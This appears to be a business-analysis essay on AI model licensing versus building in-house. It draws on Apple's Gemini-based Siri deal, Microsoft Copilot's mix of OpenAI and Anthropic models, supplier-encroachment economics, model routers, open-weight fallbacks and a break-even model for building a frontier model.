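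Under new privacy terms for Fable 5, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect misuse, whereas it keeps none from its other models in Copilot. GitHub left Fable 5 off by default for companies, and administrators had to accept the terms before anyone could use it. Anthropic admitted that the policy had "real costs for us with customers" but kept it. By September GitHub could offer the next version, Fable 5.1, without data retention to some large customers, so customer pressure may have changed the terms.

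The model's behavior changed too. Harvey (2026), in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*, reported new safeguards and mixed reactions from developers when the model returned in July. Some users complained that it now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding work. Anthropic said some routine coding requests would go to an Opus model instead. A platform owner that had advertised Fable 5 would have been selling a somewhat different product from the one it tested.

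Governments now influence release dates as well. OpenAI confirmed in June that, under pressure from the administration, GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of government-approved customers (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). An executive order that month called for a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). The framework is voluntary, though *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that it is voluntary only in name. Government influence over release dates is awkward for a company like Apple, which ships a new iPhone every September and can't easily move the date to suit its supplier.

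Apple's arrangement with Google avoids much of this. Apple's Craig Federighi said that "we use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers" and that nobody can see users' requests, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). A change to the public version of Gemini therefore doesn't change Siri. This independence requires Apple to do the training, testing and safety work itself. A company without Apple's engineers may find a supplier's safeguards worth the occasional unwanted refusal.

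### Disintermediation: Maps and the browser

Disintermediation harms the platform owner even if the model works perfectly and the supplier keeps every promise. Users get into the habit of going to the supplier's own assistant first, and other businesses then pay the supplier to be chosen.

Apple relied on Google's map data for the Maps app it designed for the first iPhone, released in 2007. In late 2009 Google gave Android phones spoken turn-by-turn directions, which the iPhone's app never got. AllThingsD, a technology news site, reported in 2012 that Apple had asked for the feature. In return Google had wanted more prominent branding in the app, or the addition of Latitude, its service for sharing one's location with friends. Apple refused. If the report is right, Google wanted direct contact with iPhone users, and Apple could not have offered a higher fee instead.

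Apple had been buying mapping startups since 2009 and introduced its own maps with iOS 6 in September 2012, but they were full of errors. Tim Cook, its chief executive, apologized nine days later and suggested that customers try competitors' maps, including Google's, while Apple improved its own. Google released a maps app for the iPhone that December, and people downloaded it more than 10 million times in two days.

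Being the default on the iPhone mattered more than the quality of the maps. Apple told the Associated Press that by 2015 iPhone owners were using its maps more than three times as often as the nearest competitor's, though that figure probably includes requests from Siri and from other apps that open Apple's maps automatically. Still, Apple replaced a better supplier and kept most of its users. It could do this partly because it could buy map data from others, such as TomTom, and partly because it had started work three years before the switch.

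Netscape, which made the leading web browser in the 1990s, threatened Microsoft without supplying anything to Windows. Its browser ran on several operating systems, and developers could write programs for it. If enough programs ran that way, buyers would no longer need Windows to use them. Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief executive, warned his staff in May 1995 that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system." An assistant that can operate any app could do the same to a phone, since people would care less about which phone carried out their requests.

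Microsoft responded by licensing Mosaic, an early browser from the University of Illinois, from Spyglass, a small company that held the commercial rights. Microsoft turned the code into Internet Explorer and gave it away with Windows. Spyglass had expected a share of the revenue, but there was almost none, and Microsoft paid $8 million in 1997 to settle the dispute. Microsoft had a copy of the code and the right to change it, so Spyglass could not take the technology back. Spyglass also had no distribution of its own to compete with Windows. Google is in a much stronger position with Apple because it has both a popular assistant and the phones to put it on.

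The Justice Department sued Microsoft in 1998 over how it defended Windows. In 2001 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Microsoft* that the company had illegally protected its monopoly, in part by stopping PC makers from removing Internet Explorer. The court ruled this way even though Netscape was still only a potential threat to Windows. A platform owner that hides or weakens an outside assistant today has to expect similar scrutiny. The European Commission has already ordered Google to open Android to competing assistants.

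Gates was right about the browser, though the change took well over a decade. People now do much of their computing in a browser on whatever device they have, and Microsoft still makes plenty of money from Windows. The analyst Ben Thompson makes a comparable prediction about Apple in his newsletter, Stratechery. Apple has lasted 50 years by integrating hardware and software, and he predicts that if AI defeats it, it will be because the valuable point of integration has moved elsewhere. Stratechery's *The iPhone's Last Stand* describes how that might happen. Software agents can work for hours after a request that takes a few seconds, so the quality of the screen and the apps matters less.

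Disintermediation can happen without a license. Netscape threatened Windows without a contract, and iPhone owners can install the Gemini app whether or not Apple pays Google for a model. A license can even slow disintermediation by making the platform's own assistant good enough that people don't look for another. It makes the problem worse if it brings the supplier closer to users, for example by giving it on-screen branding, user data or a default position. Google reportedly asked for branding in the Maps negotiations, and Apple has given Google none of the three in the Siri deal.

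### When a competing supplier keeps supplying

Economists call it "supplier encroachment" when a supplier sells directly to the same consumers as a company it supplies. Wadhwa and Kavitha (2026), in *What should the encroaching supplier do?*, study when such a supplier keeps supplying that company, squeezes it or drops it.

Their model has one supplier with its own product and one buyer that needs the supplier's input. The supplier moves first, choosing a wholesale price for the input and a retail price for its own product. The buyer then sets its retail price or closes. The number of people who choose the supplier's product is

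D = d − αp + εα′p′

The number of people who would take the supplier's product if it were free is d, its price is p, and α (alpha) is how many of them leave for each extra dollar. The buyer's price and price sensitivity are p′ and α′, so α′p′ is the number of people its price drives away. ε (epsilon) is the fraction of those people who go to the supplier instead. If ε is 0, customers are completely loyal, and if it is near 1, they treat the two products as interchangeable.

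A simplified example with no costs shows how the supplier benefits. Each product has 100 potential customers and loses one for each dollar of its price.

| | Loyal customers (ε = 0) | Half of those who leave switch (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | $50 | $100 |
| Supplier's retail price | $50 | $100 |
| Buyer's retail price | $75 | $125 |
| Supplier's profit | $3,750 | $8,750 |
| Buyer's profit | $625 | $625 |

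Prices rise as the products become more alike, whereas in normal competition they would fall. The supplier sets both its own price and the buyer's main cost, so it can raise them together. The supplier keeps the whole gain, and a buyer with fixed costs above $625 would have to close.

The supplier could also refuse to supply the buyer. Its earnings would then depend on the fallback rate, the share of the buyer's customers who would come to the supplier if the buyer's product disappeared. In the example with ε = 0.5, the supplier would earn $5,625 from a cut-off if half of them came and $9,025 if 90% did. It would earn more by cutting the buyer off than by supplying it only if more than 87% came.

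Wadhwa and Kavitha find the same pattern. When customers are loyal, both sides make money. When they aren't and the fallback rate is low, the supplier may push the buyer to break-even, and a stronger buyer's product can make this more likely. When the fallback rate is high, the supplier does best by closing down one of the two products. In some intermediate cases, it runs its own product at a loss. Earlier studies they review found that a supplier's direct sales can help the buyer by lowering the wholesale price.

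Wadhwa and Kavitha's model explains the Cursor decision poorly. Developers who lost OpenAI's models there could still use Claude and Grok, or connect their own OpenAI accounts, so the share who moved to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was probably far below 87%. The model therefore implies that OpenAI should have kept supplying Cursor and raised the price. Fear of distillation is a better explanation, but the model excludes it because the buyer in it can't learn to make the input. IDC suggests that Anthropic, which restricted Windsurf, continued to supply Cursor partly because it wanted computing capacity from SpaceX.

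For Apple, the prediction depends on which products compete. People are fairly loyal to their phones, so if Google thinks of Siri as part of the iPhone, both companies can profit from the deal for years. But people can have Siri, Gemini and ChatGPT on the same phone and switch between them in seconds. If Google thinks of Siri as a competing assistant, it has a reason to charge more or hold back its best work. Apple's protection is a second supplier, which the model leaves out.

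### Whether Apple is handing power to Google

In June 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argued in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* that Apple risked relying too much on its competitor and giving Google leverage. Fortune (2026) had already called Apple's need for partners, first OpenAI and then Google, a worrying sign in a company known for making its own technology.

Google has leverage only if ending the deal would hurt Apple more than Google. Apple's main risk is with the next generation of models, when Siri might fall behind the assistant on Android without Gemini or something as good to learn from. Google could then ask for more money at renewal, or for the kind of visibility it reportedly wanted in Maps. Fortune suggested that the deal might eventually lead to the Gemini app being preinstalled on iPhones.

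One reply is that Apple controls the device, including what the side button opens and which assistant can read a user's messages. Its 2012 switch from Google Maps to Apple Maps showed how valuable a default is. This control does more to protect Apple from a supplier coming between it and its users than from a higher price. The defense is also weaker than it was in 2012 because regulators have started to limit such control.

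Another reply is that Apple can change suppliers. Fortune treats the move from OpenAI to Google as a sign of weakness, but the move also showed that Apple could leave a supplier. The comparison is limited, though, because ChatGPT was only an optional extra and Apple had little to rebuild. To leave Google, Apple would have to find another company that let it distill that company's best model.

Federighi's assurance that Apple uses none of Google's public models addresses concerns about privacy and sudden changes in model behavior well, but not Olson's point about leverage, because a company can depend on a supplier as much for a custom model as for a standard one.

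The technology writer M.G. Siegler compared the deal with Apple's alternatives. He thinks Apple should have bought its own equivalent of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but that it is now too late and too expensive to do so. He considers paying Google "awkward" but the correct decision. He and Olson could both be right, since a company can choose the best option available and still lose power.

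Olson's argument is strongest for the hardest tasks, where Apple has said least about how much it relies on Gemini. Developments over the next few years could settle the disagreement.

| Evidence | Would support Olson | Would support Apple's defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Terms at renewal | The fee jumps, or Gemini gets a place on the iPhone | The terms stay similar, or Apple leaves |
| A version of Siri refined on another company's model | Users and testers find it clearly worse | They can't tell the difference |
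| New abilities in Gemini on Android | Siri gets them much later, or never | Siri gets them within a few months |
| Where iPhone owners take their requests | More of them start with the Gemini app | More of them start with Siri |

The last row needs a control group, because use of every assistant is growing. iPhones too old for the new Siri provide a rough one. If the Gemini app spreads as fast on new iPhones as on old ones, the better Siri isn't keeping users away from it. Owners of new phones may be keener on AI, so the comparison should also account for how fast the app was growing on each group of phones before September 2026. Apple can't see everything that happens inside other companies' apps, but firms such as Sensor Tower estimate app use and could probably compare it by phone model.

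## Using several models, and what waiting is worth

Apple's best protection against Google is a second supplier. Some platform owners already buy from two or more model developers, which economists call multi-homing. Multi-homing costs extra because the platform owner has to test and maintain every model. In return, the owner can give each task to the model that does it best or most cheaply, and can put off deciding whether to build a frontier model of its own.

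### How a request reaches a model

Users can pick a model from a menu, or software called a router can pick one for each request. Microsoft sells a router through Foundry, its cloud service for AI models. By November 2026, the router chose among more than 40 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Microsoft and others, according to Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*.

The router first discards models that can't serve the request, such as those that can't process pictures when the request includes one. It then uses a small machine-learning model to estimate how well each remaining model would answer, based on the text of the request, including the conversation so far and the developer's standing instructions. Microsoft trained this small model on hundreds of thousands of examples, from simple questions to long tasks with many steps.

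The router's final choice depends on its mode. In Balanced mode, it takes the cheapest model whose estimated quality is within about 1% to 2% of the best one for that request. Cost mode widens that margin to about 5% or 6%, and Quality mode ignores price, according to Microsoft. The table illustrates this for one request, with invented scores and prices.

| Model | Estimated quality | Cost of the answer | Setting that picks it |
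|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 cents | Quality |
| B | 89 | 4 cents | Balanced, with a 2% band |
| C | 85 | 1 cent | Cost, with a 6% band |

The router forwards the request and returns the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. If that model is down, the router tries the next most suitable one.

The customer pays the chosen model's usual price plus a routing fee, which the reference site LLMReference lists as $0.14 per million input tokens. Suppose a company handles a million requests, each with 5,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Sending them all to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 would cost $50,000. If the router sends 80% of them to a small model that costs a tenth as much, the bill falls to $14,000 plus $700 for the router.

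The fee matters more for cheap work. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation. Microsoft's routing fee would nearly double that price.

Long conversations make routing harder. Suppliers charge much less for text that a model has just processed, because they keep a stored version of it, called a cache. If the current model charges $5 per million tokens, and a tenth of that for cached text, rereading a 100,000-token conversation costs 5 cents. Moving to a model at half the price costs 25 cents, because the new model has no cache of the conversation. Microsoft's router accounts for this and may keep a conversation on its current model.

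The router picks a model before any answer exists, so it sometimes picks badly. One safeguard is to have a second model review the first one's work. In Copilot's Researcher tool, a feature called Critique has Claude check what OpenAI's model wrote. Another safeguard is to try the cheap model first, test its answer and use the expensive one only if the answer fails. This works well for code, which either passes its tests or doesn't, but poorly for summaries, because checking a summary properly means reading the original.

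### What suppliers need to have in common

A platform owner can easily swap one model for another only if the request format, the surrounding software, the tests and the contract terms all carry over. The format carries over most easily. For example, Microsoft's router accepts requests in OpenAI's formats and, for Claude models, in Anthropic's.

Two models can accept and return the same formats but behave differently, for example by refusing different requests or choosing different tools for the same job. In August 2026, Microsoft added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family to the router's pool and removed four older models. Customers on the default settings got the change automatically, according to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026), which quotes the cloud engineer Christos Panagiotidis: "API stability and behavioral stability are different things." Customers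 who had given Microsoft a list of approved models kept those models and received no new ones.

The models in a pool also differ in how much text they can take in at once. The router can guarantee only the smallest limit among them, so adding one model with a lower limit lowers the guarantee for every request.

The software around the model matters as much as the format. Copilot Cowork, which carries out long office tasks, began as a joint project between Microsoft and Anthropic, using Claude and the same control software as Anthropic's own Cowork product. In July 2026 Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the preferred model there, according to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*. Control software written with one supplier can therefore run a competitor's model, though Microsoft published no comparison of how well each did.

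Microsoft took longer to work out the contracts. When it first offered Claude in Copilot in September 2025, the models ran outside Microsoft's systems under Anthropic's terms, and a customer's administrator had to switch them on, according to *Expanding model choice in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Lamanna, 2025). In January 2026 Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf under Microsoft's commitments. Microsoft then turned Claude on by default for business customers, except in the UK and most of Europe.

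Microsoft went through the same step for models that OpenAI runs itself. In *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), it told administrators that these models would be off on July 9 and would turn on automatically on July 24 unless someone opted out. If a platform owner waits for a dispute before negotiating such terms with a second supplier, the paperwork may take longer than the engineering.

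### Copilot's changing mix

Microsoft originally assumed that OpenAI would supply the model for its Office assistant. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that the assistant was buggy and did poor work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, proposed paying Anthropic for Claude, according to an October 2026 report in The Information that Michael Parekh's *Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'* (2026) summarizes. Judson Althoff, who ran the commercial business, objected to the price, since Microsoft could use OpenAI's models at no extra charge. Lamanna persuaded Satya Nadella with demonstrations in which Claude did better at spreadsheet math and made better-looking slides.

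Lamanna also argued that "model monogamy" was dangerous. A product built for years around one model becomes tailored to that model's behavior, and the company then struggles to add another. Economists make the same point about specific investment, and it is a reason to bring in a second model early, even when the first is free.

Microsoft bought Claude through Amazon's cloud, which competes directly with its own, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot*. By May 2026 Claude was the default in Excel and PowerPoint. Two months later GPT-5.6 became the preferred model in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Copilot Chat and Cowork, although Microsoft didn't say whether it had reversed the May defaults. Microsoft added Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, GPT-6 Astra on September 4, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on September 22. It added Grok in November, according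 to buckleyPLANET's *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026).

Microsoft is also moving work to its own MAI models. Outlook already uses them for some tasks, and Copilot Chat is one of the next products due to use them, according to the French article *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic*.

Microsoft chooses among models largely on price. As OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's, Lamanna moved more of Copilot's long tasks back to OpenAI, where Microsoft pays only for computing. Most Office users now leave the choice to a router that tries to pick the cheapest model able to do the job. Microsoft's payments to Anthropic are still heading for over $2 billion a year, according to Parekh. That is about $67 for each of Copilot's 30 million corporate users.

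Outsiders can't easily tell whether the money was well spent. Corporate users more than doubled in 2026, and 爱范儿's *靠押注Claude，他成了微软下一任CEO热门人选* (2026) attributes this to the bet on Claude. But Microsoft also merged scattered Copilot teams and introduced new features over the same period. The return to OpenAI shows that the advantage Lamanna demonstrated in 2025 lasted less than a year. Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing chief, says there is "a new king of the hill" at least every 60 days.

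Microsoft also gained a second way to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) says that Microsoft will call the models through OpenAI's API as well as running them itself. The API helps if Microsoft runs short of servers, but not if its relationship with OpenAI breaks down.

This mix would cost most platform owners more than it costs Microsoft. Microsoft's free use of OpenAI's models gives it a cheap option for every task, so it can be selective about when to pay Anthropic. A company with two ordinary API contracts pays for every token whichever model it uses, and may lose volume discounts by splitting its business.

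### Alexa+ and Galaxy phones

Amazon introduced Alexa+, a new version of its assistant, in February 2025. Alexa+ runs on Amazon's own Nova models and on Anthropic's Claude, and Amazon says its software matches each request to a suitable model. The connections to lights, music and booking services belong to Amazon and work with either model. Amazon can therefore move one type of request from Claude to Nova by testing Nova on it and changing the routing. Both models run on Amazon's cloud, so switching between them doesn't send customers' requests to a new company.

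Users of Alexa+ see only Alexa, whereas Samsung has mixed its suppliers openly. Its phones have combined its own small models with Google's Gemini since the Galaxy S24 in January 2024. On the S25, a year later, a long press of the side button opened Gemini instead of Bixby. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Samsung planned to double its devices with AI features, which rely largely on Gemini, to 800 million that year.

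Samsung then added a third assistant, from the search company Perplexity, which has its own wake phrase. The terms Google sought from Samsung in 2017 would have prohibited this, and the American court's 2025 decision now bars Google from demanding similar terms. In an unusual arrangement, Google also pays Samsung to preinstall the Gemini app, a Google executive testified in 2025, so Samsung earns fees from a supplier that also improves its phones.

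The two designs protect against different losses. If Gemini became worse or more expensive, Samsung's customers could easily turn to Perplexity or Bixby. But people who get used to asking Gemini can do the same on any Android phone, which makes it easier to leave Samsung. Amazon's customers get used to asking Alexa instead, but Amazon has to do the testing and routing that Samsung leaves partly to the user.

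### Open weights as a fallback

A platform owner's second model can also be one that its developer cannot withdraw. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Within weeks Tencent, which owns the messaging app Weixin, was testing R1 in Weixin's search and offering it in its assistant Yuanbao alongside its own Hunyuan models. In March, Yuanbao briefly led the download chart for free iPhone apps in China. Tencent ran R1 on its own servers, so DeepSeek could not cut off access or see users' questions. Tencent also kept working on Hunyuan and released its own reasoning model in March.

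The open model filled a gap quickly for Tencent, but most platform owners would use one as a reserve, to keep a product running at lower quality if a better supplier left. Demirer and colleagues compared models with similar scores on a combined index of benchmarks and found the open ones about 90% cheaper. Competition explains part of the difference, since anyone with enough chips can host an open model and sell access to it. In late 2025, 14 open models had at least ten hosts, but 137 had only one, so a platform owner that doesn't want to run a model itself should check how many companies would host it.

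A platform owner also has to prepare the reserve before an emergency, with tested prompts, server capacity and perhaps legal approval. American companies may hesitate to rely on a Chinese model. Amazon appealed to that worry on December 1, 2026, when it released the weights of a model called Ergo. According to The Rundown AI, a newsletter, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost.

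A company could combine the two by trying Ergo first. If Opus costs $1 a task, 100 tasks cost $100 and yield 85 successes. Running Ergo on all 100 costs $10, and sending the 35 failures to Opus costs another $35. If Opus succeeds on every task that Ergo does, the company still gets 85 successes, for $45. The saving depends on recognizing Ergo's failures. Software tests can often catch them, but by the time a user is annoyed, it is too late.

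The usual explanation for why a company would give away a model it spent heavily on is that firms profit when complements, the things people buy alongside their product, get cheaper. The programmer Joel Spolsky popularized this idea in a 2002 essay. Amazon, for example, rents out computers, and a customer who runs a free model still has to rent them.

Suppose $10 of model use includes $6 for computing and a $4 margin for the developer. If a free model removes the margin, the price falls by 40%. If use then grows by 29%, spending on computing rises from $6 to $7.75. The 29% assumes an elasticity of 0.5, meaning that a 1% price cut raises use by about half a percent. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about 1.1 when one host of an open model cuts its price, but much of that comes from customers leaving other hosts, so demand for models as a whole responds less.

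Amazon's interests are mixed, though, because it owns part of Anthropic and rents it the computers that run Claude. If Ergo replaced Claude, Amazon would gain on its servers but lose part of that gain on its Anthropic shares. A device maker such as Apple has a simpler interest. Every cheap, good model makes a phone more useful without replacing it, unless the model's owner also has an assistant that users prefer.

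### How many models firms really use

Demirer and colleagues collected prices and usage data from OpenRouter's public pages, and two of them, who work at Microsoft, brought usage records from the company's Azure cloud. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still gave over 90% of their usage to a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mostly trying out alternatives, not dividing their work between models.

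The Azure records could overstate or understate multi-homing. They count models, not suppliers, so a firm using a large and a small OpenAI model appears to be multi-homing. OpenAI's were also the only widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm that bought Claude from Amazon as well would appear to use only OpenAI. The records end in June 2025, before Microsoft put Claude into Copilot. The 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, uses only OpenRouter data, so the evidence for concentration comes from the earlier paper.

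Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, had reached a different answer using OpenRouter data from January to April 2025. He looked at two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, and two chat apps, SillyTavern and Shapes, and found that all four used a mix of models. In both coding apps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fradkin measured apps whose users can choose a model. If half of an app's users always chose Claude and the other half always chose Gemini, the app would look evenly split even though nobody ever switched. OpenRouter also attracts people who want many models, since it sells access to them. The Azure firms were mostly choosing one model for their own software. Copilot combines the two approaches, with a default model for most people and a menu for the rest.

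A platform owner can gain from multi-homing even if it sends almost all its requests to one model. Sending 5% of requests to a second model keeps the tests of that model current and lets the owner threaten to move the other 95%. So the concentration that Demirer and colleagues found is compatible with firms keeping a working standby, though we can't tell from their data how many of those firms could have switched.

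There is a strong case for keeping the ability to switch models, because the leaders change quickly. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten most used models in December of that year had about 60% of the traffic, and none of them had existed in February. But new models don't always take business from rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other companies' models barely moved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost more than Gemini 2.5 Pro ($3 per million input tokens against $1.25) and scored lower on a coding test that Fradkin cites, yet more people used it. Either the tests don't measure something that users value, or people stay with what they know even when switching is easy.

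Open models present the same puzzle. Demirer and colleagues write that these models stayed under 30% of use despite their low prices, but in their data the share rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Popular closed models from xAI caused much of the decline. Benchmarks may overstate how good open models are, or buyers may worry about privacy and support. The low share is weak evidence against using open models as a reserve, because a company keeps a reserve in case it needs one.

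### What gets cheaper and what doesn't

Using several models also lets a platform owner wait, which is worthwhile if what it wants will soon cost less. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. On a PhD-level science test, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

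Buyers' bills haven't fallen nearly that fast. On OpenRouter, the average price paid for input stayed close to $1 per million tokens through 2025, while the benchmark index of the typical model in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Firms were "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall", according to the journal version, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Meanwhile, the most expensive training runs cost about ten times what they did in 2023.

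The gain from waiting depends on whether the product needs a fixed level of ability or the best available. Demirer and colleagues found that the models used for translation averaged 0.32 on their index, and those used for programming 0.51, when the best model scored above 0.7. Transcribing a meeting needs a fixed level of ability, and in two years a company will be able to do it for very little money. An assistant that users compare every day with the newest Gemini has to keep improving, and the cost of keeping up may rise while the platform owner waits.

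Epoch AI's figure also measures the cost of running models, not developing them. A company that waits a year will pay less to serve a model of today's quality. It will probably pay less to train one too, since it can copy published methods or start from open weights, but it could save much less on researchers and failed experiments.

### A break-even for building

A simple formula can show how bad dependence has to be before building a model makes sense. A platform owner should build if

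p · T · (f + L − u) > C

Here p is the chance that the program produces a good enough model, and T is the number of years the company would use it. The yearly license fee is f, and L is the yearly loss from depending on a supplier, for example when customers leave after a cut-off or switch to the supplier's own assistant. Upkeep, u, covers staff and retraining. C is the cost of the program, which the company pays even if the program fails. In that case, the company goes on licensing. The formula leaves out the cost of answering requests, on the assumption that this is the same either way.

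Suppose the chance of success is 60%, the company would use the model for five years, the license fee is $1 billion a year, upkeep is $1.5 billion a year and the program costs $6 billion. The expected period of use is 0.6 × 5 = 3 years, so building pays if 3 × (L − 0.5) is more than 6, where L is the yearly harm from dependence in billions of dollars. L must therefore exceed $2.5 billion a year. Because upkeep costs more than the license, the only reason to build is to avoid that harm.

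For Apple, $2.5 billion is about $12 for each iPhone sold in a year. Assuming Apple makes $300 on each phone, dependence on Google would have to reduce sales by about 8 million phones a year, or 4%, to lose Apple that much. A year in which Siri is clearly worse than its rivals might do that. A fee increase at renewal would have to be very large to cost Apple as much.

The numbers are illustrative. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same, to show which ones matter.

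| Change | Yearly loss above which building pays |
|---|---|
| None | $2.5 billion |
| Chance of success 90% | $1.8 billion |
| Chance of success 30% | $4.5 billion |
| Three years of use | $3.8 billion |
| Ten years of use | $1.5 billion |
| Program costs $12 billion | $4.5 billion |
| License fee $3.5 billion a year | Zero |
| Upkeep $6 billion a year | $7 billion |
| Future gains discounted at 10% a year | $3.1 billion |

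The fee in the seventh row is the average of the prices that Anthropic reportedly wanted from Apple. At that price, Apple would have broken even on building with no loss from dependence, whereas at Google's price the loss would have had to be large.

Upkeep is the assumption that matters most, and probably the one most likely to be too low. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025. A company that spends $1.5 billion a year can maintain a good model but can't stay at the frontier. If its users expect a frontier model, the threshold in the eighth row is more realistic. Ten years of use is also plausible only if the company retrains the model constantly, which raises upkeep.

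The result is very different for small models built for single features. Such a program might cost $50 million, have a 90% chance of success, last two years and need $20 million a year in upkeep. If it replaces $60 million a year in fees, it pays for itself even when L is zero.

### Build now or wait a year

Suppose waiting a year would cut the program's cost from $6 billion to $3 billion and leave four years of use. Building would then pay when 2.4 × (L − 0.5) is more than 3, so the threshold for L falls from $2.5 billion to $1.75 billion.

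A company with losses of $3 billion a year passes both tests, but they don't determine when it should start. By waiting, it saves $3 billion on the program but gives up one year of expected gains, 0.6 × (L − 0.5). The gains outweigh the saving only if L is above $5.5 billion. The table compares each plan's expected profit with that of licensing for all five years.

| Yearly loss from dependence | Build now | Wait a year, then build | Best choice |
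|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | –$3.0 billion | –$0.6 billion | License |
| $2.5 billion | $0 | $1.8 billion | Wait |
| $4 billion | $4.5 billion | $5.4 billion | Wait |
| $6 billion | $10.5 billion | $10.2 billion | Build now |

Between $1.75 billion and $5.5 billion, a company should plan to build later. The ordinary break-even calculation leaves out this option because it compares building now only with never building.

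The result depends on how far costs fall. A year's delay gives up one of the five years of use, so waiting can be worthwhile only if the program gets cheaper by more than a fifth. Assuming that the cost halves seems cautious for a fixed level of ability, given how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. For a company that has to match the newest models, the program might not get cheaper at all, in which case waiting would lose a year of use without reducing the cost.

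Waiting also makes hold-up more likely, as staff and software come to fit one supplier's model, and the company's best researchers may not want to spend a year adapting someone else's work. A second supplier reduces the risk of hold-up. Suppose L is $4 billion with one supplier, and adding another for $0.3 billion a year cuts it to $2 billion. The yearly cost of licensing, including the losses, falls from $5 billion to $3.3 billion. Building would then save $1.8 billion a year before the cost of the program. In the original example it has to save at least $2 billion, so adding the second supplier changes building from a good choice to a slightly losing one.

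A company can also spend part of the money first to find out whether the rest would be wasted. If a $1 billion pilot revealed whether spending the remaining $5 billion would produce a good model, the company would spend the rest only in the 60% of cases that succeed. The threshold would fall from $2.5 billion to about $1.8 billion, without a year's delay. No real pilot is that reliable, and a team that can train a good spreadsheet model may still fail at a general assistant. Microsoft learned some of this from its first MAI models at a modest price, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models kept answering most of Copilot's requests.
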